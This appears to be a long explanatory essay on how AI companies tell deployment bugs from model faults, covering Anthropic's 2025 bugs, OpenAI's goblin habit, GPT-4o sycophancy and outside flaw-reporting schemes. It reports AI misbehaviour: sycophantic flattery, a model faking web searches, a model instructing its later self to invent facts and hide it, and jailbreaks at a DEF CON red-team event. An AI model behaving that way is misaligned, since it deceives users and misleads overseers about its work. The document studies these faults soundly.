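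### Why the complaints looked ordinary

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. It said the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. People often claim that a chatbot has become stupider. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* mentions similar complaints in August 2024, and accusations in the second half of 2023 that OpenAI had made GPT-4 "dumber". Willison said such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. A company that had already seen several rounds of them would naturally be slow to react to more.

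The reports also contradicted each other. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and some users had problems while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic wrote that it looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change, because the change had seemed standard.

Anthropic's own tests didn't show the problem either. The company said this was because it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and Claude normally gets 80% of them right. With a fresh set of questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the requests went to the wrong server and Claude failed every one of them, the score would drop by only about 0.6 points, too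 little to notice in a single run. The real drop would be smaller, because many misrouted requests still got a usable answer.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback. It acknowledged that these limits protect users but keep engineers from examining the exchanges they need to find or reproduce a bug.

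Todd Underwood, one of the two engineers who had studied Google's pipeline, had described much of this problem four years earlier in a conference talk, *ML Outage Fable* (2021). He warned that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents are therefore "detected first in public". By 2025 he was head of reliability at Anthropic, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his apology for "a rough summer". Microsoft had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues found that people, either customers or engineers, reported 38.3% of its generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. Of the generative AI incidents reported by people, 6.6% were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those raised by automatic monitors. Companies therefore have a good reason to take complaints seriously, though an incident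 ticket is more formal than an angry post.

Anthropic then developed evaluations that can more reliably distinguish working versions of the software from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also replaced the approximate method for finding the top tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

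Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought these plans missed something simpler. He was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code gives a known right answer. The test Anthropic showed for the compiler bug only printed its results, and Hearn objected that the company was mainly planning more evaluations. He has a point, at least for the compiler bug. A unit test could check directly that the most probable token is still on the list, whereas an evaluation has to detect a slight drop in a noisy score. But a unit test on the sampling code wouldn't have caught the routing error.

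### Where the argument is weak

Timing is limited evidence that a change caused a complaint. A company that releases several changes a day will find a recent change before every complaint, whatever the real cause. The 29 August spike followed a change, but the underlying routing error was more than three weeks old by then. Reports can also cluster without any change to the software. When a prompt spreads on social media, as the emoji prompt for Copilot did, thousands of people may get the same strange reply within a day.

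If complaints begin just after a company releases a new model, the timing gives engineers at least as much reason to suspect the new weights as the servers. Engineers can set the weights aside only if they know the weights haven't changed, and users can't know this when a company updates its chatbot without changing the version number.

The symptoms can help show whether the deployment is at fault, but they don't settle it either. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five programs that run language models. In 102 of these, the program produced text that was plainly wrong: garbled characters in 37 cases, meaningless text in 20, results that varied when they shouldn't have in 17, abnormal length in 15, and endless repetition in 13. A fluent, well-aimed insult about a cover letter doesn't look much like any of these, so a serving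 fault seems less likely to explain it than to explain a page of gibberish.

But garbled text can also come from the weights. In September 2025, the month in which Anthropic explained its stray Thai and Chinese characters, the Chinese company DeepSeek released new weights for its V3.1 model. In response to users' feedback, DeepSeek (2025) promised fewer mix-ups between Chinese and English and "no more random chars". The notice doesn't explain what had gone wrong, but the release of new weights strongly suggests, without proving, that DeepSeek traced a very similar symptom to what its model had learned.

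The reverse mistake, blaming the model for a fault in the deployment, is also possible. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, that cut the score of Google's open model Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30% without triggering an error message. When the researchers gave the model a sum about a food order, it got the price of each item right but wrongly added them up to $100. The same model running in different software answered $29. Anyone who saw only the first answer would probably have concluded that Gemma was bad at arithmetic. The developers spent months misdiagnosing the problem before finding the error in how vLLM handled the model's attention to earlier text.

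### What a company gains from finding a bug

When a company announces that a deployment bug caused a strange output, it is also saying that the model was not at fault. A deployment bug has a start date and an end date, and users can stop worrying once it is fixed. A fault in the weights raises harder questions about why training produced it, why safety tests missed it, and what else the model might do. The company may also need to train the model further to remove the fault. These differences probably sometimes affect how hard a company keeps looking after it has found a plausible bug.

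A company's announcement can also leave the cause open. In August 2025, Google said it was working on a fix for comments in which Gemini called itself a failure, according to a news report cited in *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of emotional instability in language models. A "fix" could mean a change to the serving software, the system prompt or the weights, and only a change to the weights would amount to admitting that the model was at fault. xAI was more explicit about Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, saying that its underlying model was not the cause.

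Anthropic's bug explanation also addressed many users' suspicion that the company was deliberately making Claude worse to save money on computing. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post from 9 September, pointed out that the decline overlapped with new usage limits and demanded that the company publish its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice posted the same day, denied any intentional degradation and blamed two unrelated bugs, but gave little detail. Eight days later, the postmortem gave the percentages, the dates and some of the code.

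That detail makes Anthropic's account much more credible than a bare denial. Publishing it also did the company some harm. Willison (2025), in a note titled *Anthropic*, welcomed the postmortem's openness but wrote that the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had "taken a notable hit". A company that only wanted to look good would probably have published less.

Still, Anthropic claimed more than it had shown when it wrote that the problems users reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone". It showed that three bugs existed and what they did. To show that the bugs explained all the complaints, it would have had to go through the complaints, and its engineers couldn't read most of the conversations. Some reports may have come from people who got bad outputs by chance, had moved on to harder tasks, or had noticed a weakness that Claude had always had.

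Engineers' records may also understate how often the model is at fault. Chen and colleagues sorted the causes of Microsoft's incidents into infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' usage (14.1%) and mistakes by staff (12.7%). These add up to 100%, with no category for a fault in the weights. Perhaps the weights never caused a serious incident in those four years, or perhaps nobody filed an incident when a model behaved badly and the servers were fine. The engineers sometimes advised customers to change their prompts or switch to a more stable model, which ends the incident without explaining what was wrong with the first model.

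In *SRE for ML*, a 2021 talk, Underwood described a "fuzzy demarcation" between model quality problems that came from the infrastructure and those that came from the model or its data. He had listed this among the unsolved problems of his work at Google.

### Evidence that would clear the model

A bug in the system rules out the model as the cause only if the bug explains the particular output. Some kinds of evidence can show that it does.

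The easiest evidence to get is often a comparison between groups of users. All users of a model version share the same weights, so a fault in the weights should appear at about the same rate on every platform if the prompts are similar. The output corruption affected only Anthropic's own service, not the same models offered through Amazon or Google, and the weights can't explain that difference.

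If the strange outputs stop after engineers roll a change back, that is further evidence that the change caused them. The evidence is stronger if the outputs return when engineers restore the change on a test server, since complaints can also die down because people lose interest. A handful of normal replies proves little if the strange output was rare.

The most direct test is to run the same weights in different software. Gu and colleagues use a reference implementation, a simpler and slower program that engineers trust to be correct. Developers had relied on such comparisons in about half of the 70 resolved bugs the researchers studied, but the comparisons took a lot of manual work because the two programs organise the same calculation differently. Their tool, EKKA, uses AI agents to match up the corresponding parts, then compares the results in sequence to find where they first diverge.

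Rounding makes some difference between the suspect program and the reference program inevitable, so EKKA has to distinguish it from a bug. It runs the reference program at full precision and treats the result as the right answer. It then measures the suspect program's error against that answer and divides it by the reference program's error at the same low precision. A ratio near 1 suggests that rounding explains the whole difference, while a ratio that jumps and stays high points to a bug. On a set of real faults, EKKA's first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case. It also found four new faults, which the developers confirmed.

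Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model like Claude, but they can check whether anything has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token from a service and compare the average probabilities it reports over time. The method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, and it costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It only works where a company reveals the probabilities, and a shift doesn't show whether the weights or the software changed. If complaints surge while the probabilities stay the same, though, the case for a recent change is weaker.

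An engineer with the cover-letter report has no cluster of complaints to compare with recent releases, so a list of those releases won't help much. But if the company has kept the full prompt and the reply, the engineer can run both through the reference program and see the probability of "pathetic" where it appeared, without waiting for the insult to happen again. Suppose the live service had given the word a 5% chance. If the reference program gives it one in a million, the serving software is almost certainly at fault. If the reference program also gives it 5%, the serving software worked correctly, and the cause must be in the prompt and the weights.

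## The case for treating reports as evidence about the model

If the reference program does give "pathetic" a 5% chance, the engineer has to explain why the model makes the word so likely. Some people think companies should look for such explanations much sooner, and for much smaller oddities than an insult.

All users of a model version share the same weights, so they are all exposed to any bad habit it learned in training, though most will see only a mild form of it or nothing at all. One report is weak evidence, but a small oddity that many unconnected people report may be part of something larger that the model learned. On this view, a company should trace the cause even when the oddity is harmless, because the same fault in training could teach the model something worse. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed example involving goblins.

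### The goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that these complaints led staff to check the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" as metaphors in a few replies, and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52%.

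At the time, OpenAI didn't find the 175% rise in the use of "goblin" especially alarming. The word had become 2.75 times as common, so if it had appeared in one reply in 10,000 before the rise (OpenAI didn't publish the rate), it would have appeared in fewer than three afterward. The habit also didn't show up as a sharp drop in a test score or a spike in a training measure, which would have given engineers a particular change to examine.

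Mentions of goblins returned with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and were more frequent than before. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* mentions users who complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". OpenAI's staff had also noticed, and this time they found that goblins were especially common in replies to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for that personality included instructions to be a playful and wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

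Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its share of mentions was about 26.7 times its share of replies, while the other replies' share of mentions was only about 0.34 times their share of replies. Nerdy replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other replies.

This ratio didn't show that training was the cause. A prompt that asks for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins, and people who pick a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. An engineer in a hurry could have rewritten the prompt and closed the report.

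OpenAI's staff then examined the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The staff used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Users' tastes can't explain that preference, because each comparison was between answers to the same task. OpenAI didn't say how large the preference was, but even a small one may produce a large increase if training repeats it. A word that became 2% more common in each round would be up 175% after about 51 rounds.

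The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in replies without it. It tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. Goblin mentions stayed rare enough in ordinary replies to overlook, but ordinary replies outnumbered Nerdy ones 39 to 1 and so accounted for a third of all mentions.

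OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made this worse. Companies often reuse a model's own answers as examples when they train it further, so a tic that one reward has encouraged can end up in the general training data. When staff searched the examples prepared for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

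OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4, and employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex. OpenAI then added a line to the assistant's prompt telling it not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders found the line in Codex's public code, and Gizmodo reported that it appeared there twice.

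GPT-5.5 is probably the best evidence that the weights were involved, because it still mentioned goblins after the Nerdy prompt was gone. The evidence about where the habit began is weaker. OpenAI wrote only that its findings suggest the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, and it didn't describe the direct test, which would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. It also acknowledged that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Gizmodo reported that by April 2026 some users had been noticing mentions of creatures for at least a year, so the Nerdy reward may have amplified an existing habit.

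### How far a trained habit spreads

Outside researchers have since deliberately trained other models to use the word "Goblin". In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two small open models on answers that always contained the word, using one of 15 system prompts for each copy. They then tested each copy under the other prompts and subtracted its average goblin rate there from its rate under the training prompt. A small gap means that the habit has spread beyond the training prompt.

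When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one of the models, Llama, produced goblins 60.1% of the time under that prompt and 50.5% of the time under others, so the habit had spread almost fully to other prompts. When it was trained with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds a lot like Nerdy, the gap was about 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

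Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when nobody asks for anything else, influences its behaviour under every other prompt. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the part shared across prompts, so the new habit spreads, while training under a more distant prompt has a more local effect. To measure closeness, they averaged the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and compared the direction of that average with the direction under the default prompt. Across their four trained habits, which included flattery and cheating on coding tests, greater distance went with a wider gap, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

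This fits OpenAI's numbers fairly well. Goblins appeared mostly in replies that used the Nerdy personality and spread only slightly into the much larger volume of ordinary replies. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers gave their models direct examples of goblin answers, whereas OpenAI's model learned from rewards.

Another of their experiments is more worrying for companies that train models in stages, as most do. The researchers first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under a different prompt. The gap for sycophancy shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4, so sycophancy spread further than it would have without the goblin stage. The goblins themselves probably mattered little. Training under the default prompt seems to have moved the other personas closer to the default, and the effect varied between pairs of habits. A company that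 checked only for goblins would have missed the change in sycophancy.

A reward can also pass on a preference that nobody meant to put in it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2026 study, used one model's scores of another model's answers as the reward, and found that a hidden trait in the judge, such as a preference for one animal over another, could transfer to the model in training. The part of the scores that differed between judges made up only a few per cent of their variance, but the transfer disappeared in both set-ups where the researchers removed that part. The effect can be fragile. In one case, rewording the sentence that gave the judge its preference stopped the transfer.

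### An update that users liked

The goblins annoyed some users, but many enjoyed a worse fault that OpenAI had released in April 2025, in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that ChatGPT told one user that a joke proposal for a café serving soggy cereal had potential.

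OpenAI had run several checks before the launch, and they disagreed.

| Check | What OpenAI learned from it |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Results generally looked good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Those users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff who specialise in the model's behaviour | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
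| A launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

The company trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions and launched, then called this the wrong decision a week later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give much the same account, based on their and their newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version that won the A/B test, known as HH, had also made people more likely to come back each day.

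The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the launch seems harder to excuse if the employees are right.

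Users' ratings had helped create the fault. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI said that several of the update's changes had looked beneficial individually and may have done harm only in combination. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

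The thumbs buttons are one of the main ways users report bad replies, but if people enjoy a fault, they click thumbs-up, and the company sees fewer complaints as the fault gets worse. In March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. These were the reports that might have helped, though they weren't complaints, and the cause was probably neither a prank nor a broken server.

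OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. This rollback restored earlier model weights, so engineers can't tell from a rollback's success alone whether the software or the model was to blame.

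The rollback also left part of the problem in place. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT remained an echo chamber for some people through the spring and summer, until GPT-5 replaced the model in August. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. It didn't establish how much sycophancy contributed to each case, but cases like these are a strong reason to take a strange email seriously.

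Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. He thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the opinions of people who had tried the model. OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to the launch process.

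### Looking for conversations that go sour

Most people who get a bad reply never report it, so a company that relies on reports will miss a lot. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried using the conversations themselves. Reasoning models, which OpenAI calls AI judges, searched past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. Without being told what kinds of fault to expect, the judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might have caused the change, quoted their evidence, and grouped similar cases.

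Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. One user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and insisted on its answer each time the user questioned it. Another user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT's code deleted all their data. A third got almost the same "shall I go on?" question at the end of eight messages in a row. None of those messages would have looked like a fault on its own, so a screenshot of one would have been useless as a report.

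The judges also found misuse by users, such as a possible gift-card scam, which OpenAI treats separately from misbehaviour by the model.

Sheahan reports that soured conversations were twice as likely as ordinary ones to contain a violation, but doesn't give the two rates. If the rates were 2% and 1%, 98% of the soured conversations would contain no violation, and the user would have been upset about something else. The judges could find 100 violations by reading 5,000 soured conversations instead of 10,000 ordinary ones. Halving the reading is useful, but a user's bad mood still isn't a reliable sign that the model did something wrong.

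The ratio also doesn't show that violations upset people. Someone asking about a breakup may be getting sadder anyway, and ChatGPT may also handle breakups badly. A judge that has just read an angry message may be quicker to decide that the reply before it broke a rule. The study would be more convincing if a second set of judges had assessed ChatGPT's replies without seeing the user's reactions, though those reactions were the only sign of some faults, like the deleted spreadsheet.

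The judges are another source of error. OpenAI tested them on conversations that human experts had labelled, using a severity scale from 0 to 7. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely than the older models o3 and o1 did, and was better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. The judges also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, from the conversations alone. These results are reasonable grounds for trusting the judges to detect familiar faults. But OpenAI was using its own models to assess its own models, and a judge that had learned the goblin habit might well not flag it.

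The study covered only people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people who opt out use ChatGPT for more private or sensitive matters, the faults they run into may be underrepresented. A search for worsening moods is also badly suited to finding a fault like GPT-4o's, because the people who emailed Altman were delighted.

In a later, broader study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, without relying on mood. To look for faults before release, they also took real conversations with an older model, had a newer one write the next reply, and used AI graders to check it. The only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in those months was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator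 while behaving as if it had run a search. Their automated audit would have caught it before launch.

This data had gaps too. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. They also pointed out that a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. Goblin metaphors were becoming more common during the months they studied, but their findings don't list them as a new misalignment, which makes sense because a goblin metaphor hardly breaks a rule. A company could therefore search for violations on a huge scale and still miss a reward that was going wrong.

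### Whether every quirk needs an investigation

The obvious objection is that a language model has thousands of quirks, and a company that investigates them all will do little else. Many of these investigations will find nothing. If a company tracks 50,000 words and, after each release, investigates any change in a word's use so large that chance alone would produce it only once in 1,000 times, it will get about 50 false leads per release. Users' interests also change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A rise soon after a launch is therefore weak evidence that the new weights caused it.

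I would be unfair to the other side to pretend that they want a full inquiry every time.

A company can start with the quickest checks and run slower ones only if those turn something up. Counting a word and splitting the count by model version and personality are both quick. Comparing rewards takes longer, and retraining a model takes longer still. In November OpenAI seems to have stopped soon after the count. If staff had also split the mentions by personality then, they might have found the Nerdy connection before GPT-5.5 started training and avoided shipping another model with the same habit.

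Software can also do some of the later work. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) tested Obj-Disco, a tool that compares a model's outputs over the course of training and describes in words what the reward actually encourages. On a reward meant to promote helpfulness, it identified a bad objective, such as being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials, compared with 23.5% for the best alternative. It found no such objective in the remaining trials, and the reward model was small, so a company couldn't take a clean result as proof that a reward was sound.

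Defenders of this approach also doubt that anyone can tell in advance which quirks are harmless. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that was learning to write small software tools. Early in training, tools with extra helper functions worked better and earned higher rewards, so the model wrote more of them. A few steps later, its code was so elaborate that the main function no longer had the name the rest of the system expected, and the tools broke. The overall reward showed little sign of the problem because the same style had gone with correct answers earlier, and only a separate count of mismatched names revealed it.

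*the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay published the week after OpenAI's account, takes the argument further. Its title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. The essay calls the goblins "the cleanest evidence we have" for the mechanics behind that story. They are good evidence for one part of it, that a reward can teach a model something its designers never intended and didn't notice for months. But the model had picked up a turn of phrase, and as far as anyone knows, it wasn't pursuing goblins at the expense of anything else.

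People have also found more serious faults while using models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees trying a model built for long tasks ran into failures that the company's pre-release tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring before restoring access.

A company can report a problem before it has finished investigating it. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of misalignment whether or not it had explained or fixed the behaviour. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the six cases OpenAI released with the new policy. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol was writing summaries that would let it continue a long task, and it sometimes used them to tell its later self to deceive the user. When some historical information wasn't available, it told its later self to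 make it up and "be transparent only if asked". This happened in training, but a user who received such an invented answer couldn't have seen the instruction behind it.

It's hard to judge from the published cases how often this kind of tracing succeeds. OpenAI wrote about the goblins after it had found a cause, and a company has little reason to write about a search that failed. Without a count of the failed searches, outsiders can't estimate how much work it takes, on average, to find a cause.

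Companies may also be able to stop a habit from spreading without knowing what it is. Zhao and colleagues penalized the model during training when its answers under its default prompt drifted from what they had been before. In Llama, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%. In a separate test with rewards, the same idea cut cheating on coding problems from 42–55% to 0.2% or less, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. The researchers have tried this only on small models.

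## The case for letting outsiders report and judge flaws

In every investigation so far, the company that made the product has decided the cause. Microsoft concluded that people had crafted the prompts behind Copilot's disturbing replies, and Anthropic concluded that three bugs explained all the complaints about Claude. Both may have been right, but nobody outside could check because the companies kept the conversations and logs private.

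Some researchers want reports to go to people outside the company as well, in a form those people can test. They argue that the company has a stake in the answer, because a fault in the model's weights is usually the most awkward cause for it to find. This can matter even when everyone is honest, since an engineer with a hundred open reports may stop at the first explanation that closes one.

A company's interest doesn't always determine what it discloses. OpenAI volunteered embarrassing accounts of the goblins and of GPT-4o's flattery. Outsiders have interests too. A researcher may want a bounty, and a critic of AI may be glad of a bad example. So the view is a fairly weak argument for handing the decision to someone else, but a much stronger one for requiring evidence that people with different interests can all examine.

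### Two days with OLMo

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a version of this idea at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, where 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days they filed 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits, so the organisers first wrote a model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately filled it with claims that OLMo couldn't meet. The judges then considered whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the card.

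The evidence consisted of prompts, replies and a written argument about what they showed. The event's software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't invent an output or leave out attempts in which OLMo had behaved well. The judges spot-checked the data and found several reports whose arguments didn't match it.

To see why the full record matters, suppose the card says that the safety filter misses no more than 1% of harmful requests. Someone who tries 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the filter even if the claim is true, so a screenshot of one success shows very little. If the record shows that 15 of the 300 got through, the claim looks false, because a 1% miss rate would produce that many less than once in a million such tests. (This assumes that the 300 are a fair sample of harmful requests, and a hacker naturally picks the ones most likely to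 work.)

McGregor and colleagues call the second kind of result a systematic flaw. A single bad output may be a sign of one, or it may fall within a failure rate that everyone already knew about. Their example is lawyers who submitted court papers citing cases a chatbot had invented. The harm was real, but the incident alone doesn't show whether the chatbot was failing at its usual rate or had some deeper problem.

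Most participants began by submitting single bad outputs. One security engineer submitted a series of jailbreaks, each a single prompt that had worked, and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. The judges then introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside the $500 award for systematic failures. This kept people participating but also brought in a large number of jailbreaks, which were easy to mass-produce. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure. The engineer complained again, discussed it with the judges several times, and then produced better evidence. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

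The reports also exposed a mistake in the set-up. OLMo ran with a second model, WildGuard, meant to catch harmful requests and replies. While processing reports, the judges discovered that when WildGuard flagged a request, the system only sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. OLMo could still comply, and this set-up made jailbreaks easier. The participants' reports showed that something was wrong, but because participants couldn't see this setting, people with inside access had to trace part of the problem to the deployment.

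Judging was difficult in several ways. Each report needed something like a small peer review, so the judges did quick checks first and sent most submissions back at that stage. Whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, or on the law and customs of a particular country. Some reports needed a lawyer, or someone who could tell whether a chemical formula was dangerous. Participants had no tool for labelling outputs as safe or unsafe, and many needed help in person to understand what a good report looked like. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without that help, which a company couldn't easily give to millions of users.

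The exercise was also not fully independent. Outsiders wrote the reports, but the panel came from OLMo's own safety programme, with volunteers to take the participants' side in discussions. One policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, a use which the card could be read as supporting, and that some of the advice was wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. The change warned responsible users but didn't stop the model from giving the advice. If flaws are judged against the developer's own description of its product, the developer can always remove one by narrowing the description.

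### A standard report and legal protection

The next year, some of the same researchers used these lessons to make a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, whose lead authors include Shayne Longpre of MIT and Ruth Appel of Stanford. Stanford HAI summarises the paper in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). The researchers observed that people either email a flaw privately to a developer and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company, but neither approach ensures that anyone fixes it.

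Longpre and his co-authors recommended a standard flaw report that borrows from how security researchers describe software vulnerabilities. It would help recipients reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it was. People reporting flaws would follow good-faith rules, such as avoiding harm to users and protecting privacy. The proposal also included a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse that would list known flaws and record what developers did about them. Appel argued that many flaws are "transferable", meaning that models with similar training data or designs may share them.

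The researchers also wanted companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts. This matters even for a complaint as small as the cover-letter insult, because an outsider might need thousands of runs to reproduce a rare insult, which an automated abuse filter could easily mistake for an attack. Companies have good reason to ban real attackers, who may claim to be researchers, so the promise would depend on clear rules for telling attackers from good-faith testers.

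Companies already have a way to warn one another about some flaws. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement to share information among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, but only where national security or public safety is at stake. It wouldn't cover an unprovoked insult from a model, and the public can't see how the companies use it.

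### One form for many companies

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) went on to build a reporting tool, starting by comparing 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and public incident databases. They found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw, or even that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for it. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, and nine offered a way to publish them. OpenAI's form for objectionable content, probably the nearest fit for reporting a rude chatbot, had neither.

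The forms also differed greatly in what they collected. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had 53. Most asked only for the model's name or left other details to free text. Developers told the researchers they also needed the version, the user's location, and whether the user had reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Anthropic's routing fault shows why, since it affected the company's own service far more than the cloud providers' versions.

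Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. The FLARE-AI form therefore has six required fields and a longer path with up to 30, most of which appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. The required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. People who can't identify the model can choose "unknown", and contact details are optional.

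| Part of the form | What the reporter enters | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | Whether the flaw has already hurt people, rights, property or infrastructure | Separating incidents from hazards |
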